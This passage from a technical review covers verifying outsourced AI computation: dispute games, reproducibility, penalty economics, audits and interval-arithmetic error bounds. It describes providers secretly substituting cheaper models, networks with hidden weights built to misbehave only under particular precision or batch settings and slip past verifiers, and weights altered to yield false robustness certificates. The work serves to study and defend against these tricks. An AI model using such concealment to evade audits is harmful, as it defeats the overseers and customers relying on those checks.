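For example, a training run of a million steps might have 100 checkpoints, one for every 10,000 steps. If two providers disagree, the referee compares their checkpoint hashes to find the first interval in which they diverge. Both providers rerun those 10,000 steps and hash their state every 100 steps. Then they rerun the first 100 steps on which they disagree and hash every one. Each provider reruns 10,100 steps in total, or about 1% of the training, to find the disputed step. The checkpoints for an 8-billion-parameter model would take up a few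 terabytes.

The referee then searches for the disputed operator within that step. If the providers disagree about which operator comes next, she consults the agreed graph. If they disagree about an input, she asks for a Merkle proof of where it came from. She runs the operator herself only if they agree on the operator and its inputs but not on the output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the whole model.

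Verde's dispute procedure has been built, but the published measurements cover only the arithmetic it relies on. The referee, which can be the client, hasn't been put on a ledger, partly because Ethereum's contracts have no built-in floating-point arithmetic (Agatha's contract imitates it with whole numbers).

A ledger provides reliable deadlines, a public record of each move, and a way to hold deposits without trusting a person. Yao and colleagues use Ethereum for these jobs in TAO, but note that a trusted central coordinator could do them instead. In the medicine example, the regulator could be that coordinator.

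### How to make honest runs match

Agatha, opML and Verde require honest runs to match exactly, but rounding differences often prevent this. Zheng and colleagues got five different hashes when they ran the same matrix operation in five software packages on one processor. Two honest parties whose results differed in this way would end up in a dispute over an operator that neither had falsified, and the contract would still take one party's deposit.

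The most direct remedy is to fix the order of addition, as Arun and colleagues do in RepOps, their library of operators. Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU work on many sums at once but adds the terms within each sum one by one in a fixed order, which leaves some of the chip idle. The table shows how much longer RepOps takes to run than standard software.

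| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, each answer takes about twice as long as usual, and refereed delegation requires at least two providers, so the client pays for roughly four times the usual computing. The overhead may be higher for a commercial service, because RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, whereas large models generally use shorter number formats and many GPUs. Arun and colleagues expect the approach to carry over to these settings, but they haven't shown that it does.

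The training method of Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), which Arun and colleagues summarize, lets the order of operations vary. Each machine calculates in 64 bits and rounds the result to 32. Two honest machines nearly always round to the same number, but they can differ when a value is very close to halfway between two 32-bit numbers. For instance, 16,777,216.9999 rounds down to 16,777,216 and 16,777,217.0001 rounds up to 16,777,218. The provider therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the verifier rounds the same way.

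This makes training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, a smaller slowdown than with RepOps, but the log takes up 18 MB per training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which would add up to 1.8 TB over 100,000 steps. Arun and colleagues also object that the differences aren't guaranteed to stay small enough for the method to work.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to keep the fast standard routines and hold everything else fixed. *EigenAI* (2026) describes an optimistic verification service that specifies the GPU model, the driver version and the order of addition. The batch size is harder to fix because it changes with demand. Batch-invariant routines group each sum the same way regardless of the batch size, but they are slower because they can't use the fastest grouping for each batch. In a comment on the LessWrong post *a system overview for near term low trust AI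 compute*, Cankaya says that the inference code for DeepSeek V4 already works this way. Recording the batch size instead avoids the slowdown but gives the verifier more work.

The last option is to replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the format. Agatha uses whole numbers for its heaviest operators, and Zheng and colleagues put the typical loss of accuracy at around 1% or less. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports a language model with half a billion parameters that runs entirely on whole numbers. The model produced identical hashes on two chips with quite different designs, an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server chip.

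However, the whole-number version is a slightly different model. Its top-ranked next token matched the original's at 509 of 512 positions in a test text. A regulator who had tested the original would also have to test the whole-number version before relying on it.

Storing numbers as integers doesn't by itself make a computation reproducible. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured several systems for running models on small devices, and none was exactly reproducible. One used 8-bit integers, but its results for one input varied with the other inputs in the batch. This system was "dynamic", meaning that it chose the scale of its integers while running, and the other inputs presumably affected that choice.

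### Is exact reproducibility necessary?

Dunham (2026) makes the strongest claim for exactness, that determinism is necessary for trustworthy AI, and supports whole-number inference with 82 tests across processor designs and 356 attestations on a blockchain. Results like these can show that exact agreement is achievable, but no number of tests can show that trustworthy AI requires it. An attestation on a blockchain mainly establishes that somebody posted a hash.

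TAO resolves disputes between machines whose results differ slightly by narrowing the dispute to one operator and checking its result against a tolerance. This is a fairly clear counterexample to Zheng and colleagues, who had argued that tolerances couldn't work. They saw no way to limit how far two honest runs could differ, because some operators greatly magnify small differences (dividing by a number close to zero, for example). Their objection is strong against a single tolerance for a whole model, but much weaker once the dispute has narrowed to one operator, because both sides have then agreed on its exact inputs and only rounding inside it can make honest results differ.

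Dunham's claim is easier to defend if it is limited to hash comparisons and audits that must leave no room for cheating, both of which do require an exact match. Cankaya's worry that work could be hidden within the tolerance is serious when the parties are rival countries, but probably less so for a regulator who suspects that a company has swapped in a cheaper model.

Determinism also isn't enough for trust, because the dispute game would confirm dangerous advice as correct if the approved model gave it. People have to judge the output some other way. For example, in *Cognitive oracles*, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) add a human jury to a system that awards carbon credits based on satellite images. A cryptographic proof shows that the classifier ran correctly, and the jury hears complaints that it misread the image. Esposito et al. found that the system makes economic sense only if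 disputes are rare.

### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose an honest computation costs the provider h and a dishonest one costs c. The verifier catches a dishonest result with probability d and wrongly rejects an honest one with probability f. The penalty is P, and the customer pays the same price in either case. On average, honesty costs h + fP and cheating costs c + dP. Honesty is cheaper when

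P > (h − c) / (d − f)

If the honest computation costs $1.00, a smaller model costs $0.20, and the verifier catches 5% of false results with no false alarms, the penalty must exceed $0.80 / 0.05 = $16 to deter cheating. This minimum rises to $20 if the false alarm rate is 1%, and to $80 if it is 4%. At 5%, no penalty works, because the verifier punishes honest and dishonest providers equally often.

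The contract can take only what the provider has deposited, and the deposit stays locked during the challenge period. If honest computing costs a provider $1 million a week, the challenge period is seven days, and each answer needs a separate deposit, the provider would have to lock up about $16 million.

The total is much smaller if one deposit covers all the answers and the provider loses all of it the first time it is caught. A provider that cheats on 100 answers has a 99.4% chance of being caught at least once, if the checks are independent. The deposit then only needs to exceed the total savings from cheating, about $800,000 for the week.

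However, a shared deposit makes false alarms far more dangerous. If a provider answers a million questions a week and someone checks them all with a test that wrongly rejects one honest answer in a million, the provider has about a 63% chance of losing the whole deposit each week. This is the best practical argument for exact reproducibility, because requiring an exact match then eliminates false alarms caused by rounding.

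### Why would anyone check?

The formula treats the chance of detection as fixed, but that chance depends on whether anyone checks. Rerunning a large model costs money, and if providers rarely cheat, challengers rarely earn a reward. Challengers then stop checking, which makes cheating profitable again. Conway and colleagues call this the verifier's dilemma and analyze it as a game between one provider and one validator (someone who has signed up to check results).

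In their model, neither side settles on a fixed policy. The provider cheats just often enough to make the validator indifferent between checking and not checking, which works out as

cheating rate = cost of checking / (reward for catching fraud + loss from missing it)

If a check costs $1, the reward is $60 and the loss is $40, the provider cheats 1% of the time.

The provider's deposit doesn't appear in this formula. If the deposit increases tenfold and the reward stays the same, the provider cheats as often as before. The validator checks less, because a larger penalty provides the same deterrence with fewer checks. To reduce fraud, the contract has to pay some of the larger deposit to whoever catches the fraud.

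This weakens a popular argument for optimistic systems. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten validators has an independent 50% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is honest is 99.9%. But honest validators who don't check give no protection. The validators may also not be independent, and Arun and colleagues mention that providers might share a data center and fail together. *Fortytwo* cites an optimistic AI service that has processed millions of requests without a successful attack, but if few people were checking, the record would look the same whether or not anyone had cheated.

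Conway and colleagues propose an "attention challenge" to keep validators working. The provider first posts only a hash of its result. Each validator then hashes the true result together with its own address. If this second hash falls below a set threshold, the validator must respond or pay a fine. A validator can't tell whether it has to respond without knowing the result, so it has to do the computation. Checking saves a validator money if the fine multiplied by the chance of being selected is more than the cost of the check.

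They estimate the extra cost at "only $0.002" per request. But the computation in their example costs $0.001, so the mechanism costs twice as much as the work it protects, and the validator spends another $0.001 on the check. The mechanism also fails when the result is easy to guess. If the answer is yes or no, a lazy validator can hash both possibilities with the provider's address and see which one matches the posted hash. Validators could also agree to let one of them do the computation and share the result.

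### Random audits

A regulator can avoid much of this by choosing answers at random and paying auditors a fixed fee to recompute them, whether or not they find an error. If she audits 5% of the answers and the comparison is exact, she has a 5% chance of catching any given false answer, and a penalty above $16 is enough in the earlier example. The audits add about 5% to the cost of computing, compared with at least 100% for a validator who checks everything. She could also audit 0.5% of the answers and set the penalty above $160.

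The provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check, since otherwise it could run the full model only for those. A ledger or transparency log is well suited to this because its timestamps show that the provider committed before the auditor drew the sample to check.

In *Proof of Sampling*, a protocol published in 2024, the network's participants carry out the audits. Each posted result has a random chance of being checked. When one is checked, the protocol picks other participants to repeat the computation and penalizes anyone whose result turns out to be false. Its developers argue that with suitable payments and penalties, honesty becomes the best strategy for everyone.

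Random selection avoids the expense of constant checking, but auditors can still be lazy or corrupt. An auditor who can see the provider's result can copy it and collect the fee, so auditors should have to commit to their own results before they see the provider's. A regulator could also plant a few false results and see who reports them. Collusion is harder to rule out, especially in a small network where the same few companies keep auditing each other.

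### Would a deposit deter a state or an AI laboratory?

In the examples so far, the provider cheats to save 80 cents. A laboratory that secretly trains a more capable model than it has declared may expect a lead over its rivals, and a state may expect a military advantage. If the advantage is worth $10 billion to the cheater and the chance of detection is 5%, the same formula requires a penalty of $200 billion. Nobody will lock that much in a smart contract, and a government that believes its survival is at stake may cheat whatever the penalty.

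Non-financial penalties could be larger. A laboratory could lose its license or its access to chips, and a state could face sanctions or the collapse of an agreement it values. A contract can't impose these penalties, but it can produce evidence that the other parties can check for themselves. Exact reproducibility is especially useful because a state caught with a mismatch couldn't blame it on rounding.

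The chance of detection can also be much higher than 5%. If the forbidden project needs many separate computations and inspectors have an independent 5% chance of catching each one, they are more likely than not to catch at least one after 14 computations, and they have a 90% chance after 45. This favors random audits of long projects over large deposits.

But this method works only for recorded computations. It has no chance of detecting a secret training run on unmonitored chips, whatever the penalty. Burdensome verification could even make the problem worse. In the LessWrong comment, Cankaya warns that if monitored hardware is much less convenient to use, both harmless and forbidden work will move to unmonitored hardware.

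## What does interval arithmetic guarantee about a neural network's output?

When a dispute has narrowed to one operator, the verifier still has to decide how much two honestly computed results can differ. Interval arithmetic is one way to calculate this limit. It replaces each number in a computation with a lower and an upper bound, and guarantees that the exact value lies between them.

People apply interval arithmetic to neural networks for two purposes. An auditor checking one answer knows the exact question and weights, and wants to know how far rounding could have moved the result. A safety engineer may want to know what the network could output for any input in a range, such as every slightly altered version of a photograph. The second problem is usually much harder because the intervals are already wide at the start.

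### Calculating with intervals

If [a, b] means all the numbers from a to b, the basic rules are:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [smallest, largest] of the products ac, ad, bc and bd

Multiplying two intervals requires all four products of their endpoints, because a negative endpoint can change which product is smallest. For [−1, 2] × [3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8].

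Each rule produces an interval that contains every result the operation could give for numbers in the two starting intervals. This is the *inclusion property*, and it extends to long computations. If every input lies in its interval, every intermediate result and the final result also lie in theirs.

A computer also has to round the bounds. If it rounded them to the nearest representable number, a lower bound could end up above the exact value. *Outward rounding* prevents this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the 32-bit floating-point format, which cannot represent 16,777,217, the sum 16,777,216 + 1 becomes the interval [16,777,216, 16,777,218].

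An auditor needs the interval to contain both the exact result and the machine's rounded one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that it does for sums, as long as the interval calculation adds the numbers in the same order as the machine. If the machine adds x and y, and both lie in their intervals, their exact sum is at least the sum of the two lower bounds. The interval calculation rounds that sum of lower bounds down to get the new lower bound. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and rounding down never gives more than any other kind of rounding, so the machine's result can't fall below the new lower bound. The same argument works for the upper bound, and repeating it for each addition covers the whole sum.

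In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) round interval bounds to the nearest floating-point number, as the machine does. Their intervals contain every result the machine could produce using the same order of operations, but may not contain the exact mathematical result.

### Why the intervals become too wide

Suppose x lies in [0, 1]. Then x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two copies of x as if they could take different values. This is the *dependency problem*, and it affects neural networks badly because each layer reuses the same inputs many times.

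A network with two layers is enough to show the effect. Let x lie in [3.9, 4.1] and y in [0.9, 1.1]. The first layer computes a sum and a difference:

p = x + y, in [4.8, 5.2]

q = x − y, in [2.8, 3.2]

Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here it changes nothing, because both intervals are positive. The second layer does the same again:

r = p + q, in [7.6, 8.4]

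s = p − q, in [1.6, 2.4]

The intervals are 0.2 wide at the input, 0.4 after one layer and 0.8 after two. But r = 2x and s = 2y, so their true ranges are [7.8, 8.2] and [1.8, 2.2], each only 0.4 wide. The computed intervals are wider because interval arithmetic treats p and q as independent, although both depend on the same x and y.

Each additional copy of this small network doubles the factor by which the intervals are too wide. After ten copies, or 20 layers, they are 2^10 = 1,024 times too wide, as long as the input ranges are narrow enough to keep every interval positive.

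Overestimating the range of outputs never produces a false proof, but it can leave a true property unproven. The network would satisfy a safety rule requiring s to stay above 1.7, since s never falls below 1.8 for any permitted input, but the calculated lower bound of 1.6 is too low to prove this.

One remedy is to split the input range and treat each piece separately. For x − x, splitting [0, 1] into ten equal pieces narrows the result from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1]. This works well for one input, but halving the range of every pixel in a small 784-pixel image would create 2^784 pieces, about 10^236, so practical verifiers have to choose carefully where to split.

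Another remedy is to track formulas instead of numbers. A program that stores p as x + y and q as x − y can work out that r = 2x and get the exact range. But when the input interval to a ReLU contains both positive and negative numbers, no single linear formula describes the output. The program has to use approximate upper and lower formulas, which bring back some of the excess width.

### How far can rounding move a sum?

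An auditor checking one answer knows the inputs and weights exactly, so the intervals start with zero width and widen only because of rounding. Even so, Yao and colleagues consider it impractical to carry bounds through a deep network. In TAO, they calculate a new bound for each operator instead.

Most of the work in a neural network is adding up long lists of products, so the bound for a sum matters most. It comes from a standard model of rounding:

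computed (x + y) = (x + y)(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u

The *unit roundoff* u is the largest relative error that one rounding can cause. For a format with p significant binary digits, u = 2^−p, so the 32-bit format has u = 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8.

With three terms, the computed sum is

((x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁) + x₃)(1 + δ₂)

The first two terms pass through two roundings and the third through one. Adding n terms takes n − 1 additions in any order, so no term can pass through more than n − 1 roundings.

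The next step is to bound the combined effect of k roundings. Multiplying k factors of the form 1 + δ gives at least (1 − u)^k, which is no less than 1 − ku. It gives at most (1 + u)^k, which is no more than 1/(1 − ku) as long as ku is below 1. Either way, the product differs from 1 by at most ku/(1 − ku). Setting k = n − 1 gives the bound:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

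γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

For 4,096 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, γ is about 2.4 × 10^−4. (When the terms are themselves products of inputs and weights, each product adds one more rounding, so n − 1 becomes n.)

The bound is a fraction of the sum of the absolute values, which can be far larger than the sum itself. Suppose about half of the 4,096 terms are near 1, the rest are near −1, and the exact sum is 0.5. The absolute values add up to about 4,096, so the bound allows an error of about 1.0 in either direction. A dishonest provider could report −0.4 and stay within the bound.

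Two honest machines can in principle produce results that differ by twice the error bound, because each result can be off by up to the bound in opposite directions. The final check in TAO compares the provider's result with a 32-bit reference result and allows a difference of only one bound. An honest provider could therefore fail the check, but this would almost never happen, since both runs would have to come close to the worst case. Guaranteeing that no honest provider ever fails would require either doubling the tolerance or using a more precise reference.

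Yao and colleagues handle other operators by dividing them into small steps. At each step they add the error inherited from earlier steps to the new rounding error. In softmax, for example, if the scores are 1,000 and 998, their formula allows an error of 1,998u in the difference between them. Taking the exponential turns this into a relative error and adds another 2u, for a total of 2,000u, or about 0.012%. This bound is larger than necessary, because a computer can subtract 1,000 from 998 with no error.

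These formulas leave out products of two small errors and the rounding error from computing the bound itself. Both are probably trivial next to the slack in the bound, but a mathematically complete guarantee would have to include them. Outward rounding could account for the rounding error.

### Betting that errors cancel

Rounding errors usually vary in sign and partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, their total tends to grow with the square root of the number of additions instead of the number itself. Yao and colleagues therefore use a probabilistic bound that replaces γ with about 4u√n. For 4,096 terms, that is 1.5 × 10^−5, about 16 times tighter than the strict bound.

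The table compares bounds for a sum of 4,096 terms. The third column uses the example in which the absolute values add up to 4,096.

| Bound | γ | Error allowed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, any order | 2.4 × 10^−4 | 1.0 | 32-bit additions, each rounded to nearest |
| Strict, terms added in pairs, then pairs of pairs | 7.2 × 10^−7 | 0.003 | The machine really used this order |
| Probabilistic | 1.5 × 10^−5 | 0.06 | Errors are independent and average zero |

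The second row shows how much a verifier gains by knowing the order of the additions. When a machine adds 4,096 terms in pairs, each term passes through only 12 additions, because 4,096 = 2^12. The strict bound is then tighter than the probabilistic one, and it needs no assumption about how rounding errors are distributed.

The probabilistic bound can fail for an honest machine. For example, if a machine starts with 16,777,216 and adds 4,095 ones in sequence in 32-bit arithmetic, each 1 is lost to rounding, as in the earlier example with two ones. The computed sum is therefore too small by 4,095. The strict bound just covers this error, since it allows about 4,097, but the probabilistic bound allows only about 256. It fails here because the rounding errors all have the same sign and never cancel.

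Real inputs are rarely this regular, but hardware can also bias the errors. NVIDIA's matrix units cut off extra digits, which always makes a sum of positive numbers smaller, so the errors don't average to zero. Cutting off digits can also lose nearly twice as much per addition as rounding to nearest, so the strict bound has to grow accordingly.

Yao and colleagues state a confidence level of at least 99.93%, but this applies to a single sum, and an operator's output may contain a million of them. The guarantee therefore allows about 670 honest results to fall outside the bound, while TAO's rule penalizes the provider for even one. The true number should be much lower, because the bound is still conservative for typical data. A designer could easily restore the guarantee by replacing the 4 in the formula with 7.6. If the errors are independent, this would reduce the chance of any violation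 among a million sums to below one in a million.

### Shorter number formats

For BF16, which has 8 significant binary digits, u is 2^−8. If a machine kept the running total of 4,096 terms in BF16, (n − 1)u would be about 16, but the derivation requires it to be below 1. Putting 16 into the formula gives a meaningless γ of about −1.07.

The problem comes from the arithmetic as well as the formula. If a machine adds 4,096 ones in BF16, one at a time, the total stops at 256 because 257 rounds back to 256. That is about 94% below the correct total, and a strict bound that covered every order of addition would be too wide to be useful.

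Hardware commonly avoids this by keeping the running total in higher precision, often 32 bits, and rounding to BF16 only at the end. The 32-bit bound then applies to the sum, and the final rounding can add an error of up to 2^−8 of the result, or about 0.4%. For a sum with little cancellation, this error exceeds that from all the earlier steps. The auditor therefore has to know the formats of both the running total and the stored numbers. Yao and colleagues ran their tests in 32-bit arithmetic, which avoids the issue.

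### When an honest result falls outside the interval

Interval arithmetic guarantees bounds on the machine's result only if the order of addition is known. This limits its use as a replacement for the γ formula, though it seems more precise because it works with the actual numbers. Szász and colleagues use the numbers 1, 1 and 2^24 to show how the guarantee can fail when the order is unknown.

If the verifier adds the ones first, she gets [2, 2] and then [2^24 + 2, 2^24 + 2]. The 32-bit format can represent both results exactly, so outward rounding doesn't widen the interval, and it contains only 16,777,218. An honest machine that starts with 2^24 rounds off both ones and returns 16,777,216, so a verifier who treated results outside the interval as fraud would punish it.

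The interval still contains the exact sum, 16,777,218, but it doesn't cover every rounded result that an honest machine might produce. Szász and colleagues describe this as the difference between theoretical and practical soundness.

The γ bound doesn't have this weakness. It covers every order of addition because its derivation depends only on the number of roundings. For these three numbers, it allows an error of slightly more than 2 around the exact sum, a range that includes 16,777,216.

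The verifier could instead look for an order whose interval covers all the others. Starting with 2^24 works in this case, because it gives [2^24, 2^24 + 4]. But Szász and colleagues prove that adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest possible result, and they suspect that finding the lowest result is computationally intractable in general. Trying every order is impractical for long sums, since even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways.

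Szász and colleagues also tested whether the gap matters in practice. They hid small groups of weights that react to the order or precision of addition in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. In one version, the network's accuracy on a GPU was 98.11% with ten images per batch but 0.11% with one image per batch, although the weights and images were the same.

They then ran eight published verification programs in ten configurations. All ten detected the version just described, but they missed a version that misbehaved only at a numerical precision the verifier hadn't used. Six also missed a version that misbehaved in one of the software and hardware set-ups tested. All ten missed another version, but its hidden behavior never appeared in any of those set-ups. The experiment shows that a regulator can't rely on a certificate if the developer may be dishonest and the certificate doesn't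 cover the arithmetic used in deployment. It used one small network with weights designed to deceive, so it doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way.

Szász and colleagues think a sound verifier will probably need strong assumptions about how the network runs. If the order and precision of the operations are fixed and known, ordinary interval arithmetic is enough. This is another reason to make providers record their whole set-up, as Cankaya proposes, even when the audit tolerates small differences.

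An interval bounds the outputs that the stated weights can produce from the stated input. Even a perfect interval doesn't show who ran the computation or which model they used. A provider could get a number inside it by running a quantized copy whose result happens to be close enough, or by copying the number from someone who ran the stated model.

### Certifying a whole range of inputs

Intervals can also be used to check how a model behaves, which can support a limited version of the claim that the model is acceptable. In *interval bound propagation*, the verifier gives every input value an interval and carries the intervals through the network layer by layer. For an image, each pixel's interval might include all values within 0.1 of the original. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, the network chooses the correct label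 for every image in that range.

The two-layer network can serve as a classifier that compares r with s. If x is within t of 4 and y is within t of 1, the intervals are [8 − 4t, 8 + 4t] for r and [2 − 4t, 2 + 4t] for s. These do not overlap when t is below 0.75, so interval propagation certifies the decision up to that distance, although the decision stays the same up to 1.5.

Since r − s = 2q, the verifier can bound 2q directly instead of subtracting one wide interval from another. This gives [6 − 4t, 6 + 4t], which is positive whenever t is below 1.5. Verifiers often use this trick in the last layer, but the dependencies between earlier layers remain.

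Provably robust networks can be much less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ordinary networks reach more than 99% accuracy, while Hwang and colleagues put the best provably robust ones below 63%. They prove that for any robust classifier that a computer can run in floating-point arithmetic, some neural network makes identical decisions and has robustness that interval analysis can prove. The gap is therefore not mathematically necessary, but the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to train such a network, and it assumes one fixed order of addition.

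A certificate also covers only properties that someone can write as a mathematical condition, such as "the label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 0.1." "The model doesn't give dangerous advice about medicines" is harder to write that way, and a customer's possible questions don't form a neat range of numbers around one original question.

### Certificates that survive rounding

Range certificates usually assume exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studies how often rounding makes such certificates false, using Lipschitz constants instead of interval propagation. A *Lipschitz constant* L limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. If the correct label leads another by a margin m, and an attacker can move the input by at most ε, the label is safe when m is greater than Lε.

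For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only when ε was between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the distances people normally use, such as 0.3, a search for altered test images found no false certificates.

Murray then changed the weights as a dishonest developer might. In the digit classifier, he added a million to each value in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect. But in 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding the million rounds away small differences between the original values.

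The alteration reduced the network's accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the original certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that changed the network's decision. Similar changes to a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. These are minimum counts, because the search could have missed other false certificates.

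He solves this by requiring a larger margin, which covers Lε as before plus the most that rounding could change the outputs anywhere in the permitted range. The new check rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false and took milliseconds per image. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where further measurements of the network recovered most of the loss.

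The method has so far worked on fairly small networks. It also requires activation functions that computers can evaluate without rounding, so it works with ReLU but not with smooth functions such as the sigmoid. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but wrote the certifier in Python and did not prove that the code is correct.

### Setting a price with verified arithmetic

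*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses verified arithmetic to calculate payments from a network. The system decides which requests to accept for a scarce resource, such as computing time or electric-car charging. Customers report how much a request is worth to them, how long it will take and what it needs. To remove the incentive to lie, the system charges each accepted customer the lowest value they could have reported and still been accepted.

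The network has no simple formula for the threshold between rejection and acceptance, so the program searches for it. The network is built so that reporting a higher value can never turn acceptance into rejection. The program starts with a value that the network rejects and one that it accepts, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the threshold. If the range is $100 wide, 27 halvings narrow it to less than a millionth of a dollar.

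Each test uses *ball arithmetic*, a form of interval arithmetic that stores a midpoint and a radius. If the network's whole output interval is below zero, the program has proved that the network rejects that value. If the whole interval is zero or above, it has proved acceptance. If the interval includes both negative and non-negative values, the program repeats the search at higher precision, going from 64 bits to 128 and then 256. If the result is still undecided at 256 bits, the program reports an error.

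Even correct intervals can produce unfair prices. In an example with an exaggerated tolerance of 0.01, a modest request has a true threshold of 5.000 and a more demanding one has a threshold of 5.004. The search could return upper bounds of 5.010 and 5.004, so a customer could pay less by asking for more. Dehghan and colleagues add a small surcharge that grows with the size of the request. This raises the prices to 5.030 and 5.034, so the more demanding request costs more.

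The approach succeeds partly because each test concerns one exact input value, so all of the interval's width comes from rounding, and extra digits of precision can shrink it. Extra digits wouldn't help much with a range of images, where most of the width comes from the range itself and the dependency problem.

The system also accepts a request only if its reported value is at least the verified price. This avoids the problem that Szász and colleagues identified, because no separate, unverified run of the network decides the outcome. The design is attractive for small networks that make consequential decisions, though the network here is far smaller than a language model.

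### Could such bounds work for large models?

In the August 2024 LessWrong post *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed projects that would use mathematical proof to make AI systems and the infrastructure around them safe. In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that one of these projects wouldn't achieve meaningful bounds, partly because GPUs are nondeterministic and number formats vary.

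Omohundro declined to bet but argued that nondeterminism was no obstacle in principle. A proof can maintain intervals that contain every possible value and show that the final intervals don't overlap an unsafe region, so it doesn't have to predict the exact output.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that for a real system, such as an 8-bit version of Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, the intervals would "blow up massively" and prove nothing. He noted that interval methods already give very wide bounds for tiny models on toy problems, though he acknowledged that this is due to imperfect weights rather than rounding. In his view, any useful bound would have to assume that rounding errors behave randomly.

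Omohundro agreed that simple intervals can grow far too wide and gave x − x as an example. He suggested that splitting ranges, tracking dependencies and using advanced AI theorem provers could produce much tighter bounds. But he conceded that bounding a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, might not be fruitful. He preferred to have a powerful AI write a simpler program or network, together with a proof that it is safe. Greenblatt thought that requiring this for every dangerous application would be "cripplingly uncompetitive".

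The main disagreement is about why the bounds are wide. If the cause is the dependency problem, better methods can narrow them. Greenblatt argues instead that an adversary who controlled details like the order of addition could actually steer a large model into dangerous behavior. If he is right, even a perfect bound would be wide, and no theorem prover could help, because the safety claim would be false.

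The later experiments don't settle this. Szász and colleagues show that the order of addition can completely change a network's behavior, but only if the weights were designed for that purpose. Rounding hardly mattered in Murray's unmodified classifiers, but those networks are tiny compared with Llama 3. Omohundro's alternative has some support from the payment system, where a small network makes the decision and verified arithmetic sets the price.

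Greenblatt's pessimism about whole-model bounds seems well founded for checking a single answer, and Yao and colleagues made the same judgment when they decided to bound one operator at a time. Bounding operators separately keeps each bound meaningful but gives no direct guarantee about the final answer. A provider might combine small permitted deviations across a model's thousands of operators to change the text the customer sees.

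## How well does a system that combines a ledger with error bounds work?

TAO is the most developed published system that combines a ledger with error bounds. Yao and colleagues presented it at the EuroSys conference in 2026, after circulating earlier versions of the paper under the title "Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification". Like Agatha and Verde, TAO narrows a disagreement to one operator, but it checks whether numbers match within a tolerance instead of comparing hashes. The main question is whether a dishonest provider can exploit that tolerance.

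### Measuring how much honest machines differ

Before the first customer request, the model's owner commits to the weights, the graph of operators and the tolerances. The graphs in the tests had between 1,000 and 5,000 operators.

To set the tolerances, the owner runs the same inputs on several kinds of GPU and records how far the results differ at each operator. Yao and colleagues used 50 inputs per model and four NVIDIA GPUs (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). Four GPUs make six pairs, so each operator gets 300 comparisons.

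TAO limits the distribution of the differences across an operator's whole output. The owner can't set a separate limit for each number because the output can contain millions of them and its size changes with the length of the input. For each comparison, the owner sorts the differences by size and records the values at 22 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. The limit at each percentile is the largest value recorded there in any of the 300 comparisons, multiplied by a safety factor of 3. The owner sets separate limits for relative differences.

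Suppose that for one operator the largest median difference is 0.0000001 and the largest difference overall is 0.000004. Multiplying both by 3 gives the limits: at least half of the numbers must differ by no more than 0.0000003, and none by more than 0.000012. A provider that shifted every number by 0.000001 would stay well within the second limit but break the first. A check that uses the full set of percentiles is therefore much harder to exploit than one that uses only the maximum.

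To test whether 50 inputs were enough, Yao and colleagues measured how much the median difference at each operator changed when they left out any one input. It changed by 2% or less for nine operators in ten. This suggests that the median is stable, but the thresholds depend on the largest values, which a single unusual input can raise sharply. The better evidence is that 1,000 honest runs per model produced no disputes, although a service with millions of customers would need a far larger test.

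A provider that owns the model also has a conflict of interest, because it sets the thresholds used to check its own work. Committing to the thresholds early stops the provider from loosening them after a complaint, but not from making them too loose at the start. A regulator should therefore repeat the measurements on its own GPUs before accepting the thresholds. It needs to do this only once for each model and hardware setup.

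### Narrowing a dispute when nothing matches exactly

TAO is optimistic, so the provider's posted answer stands unless someone challenges it in time. A coordinator, which in the prototype is a set of smart contracts, keeps the commitments, deadlines and deposits.

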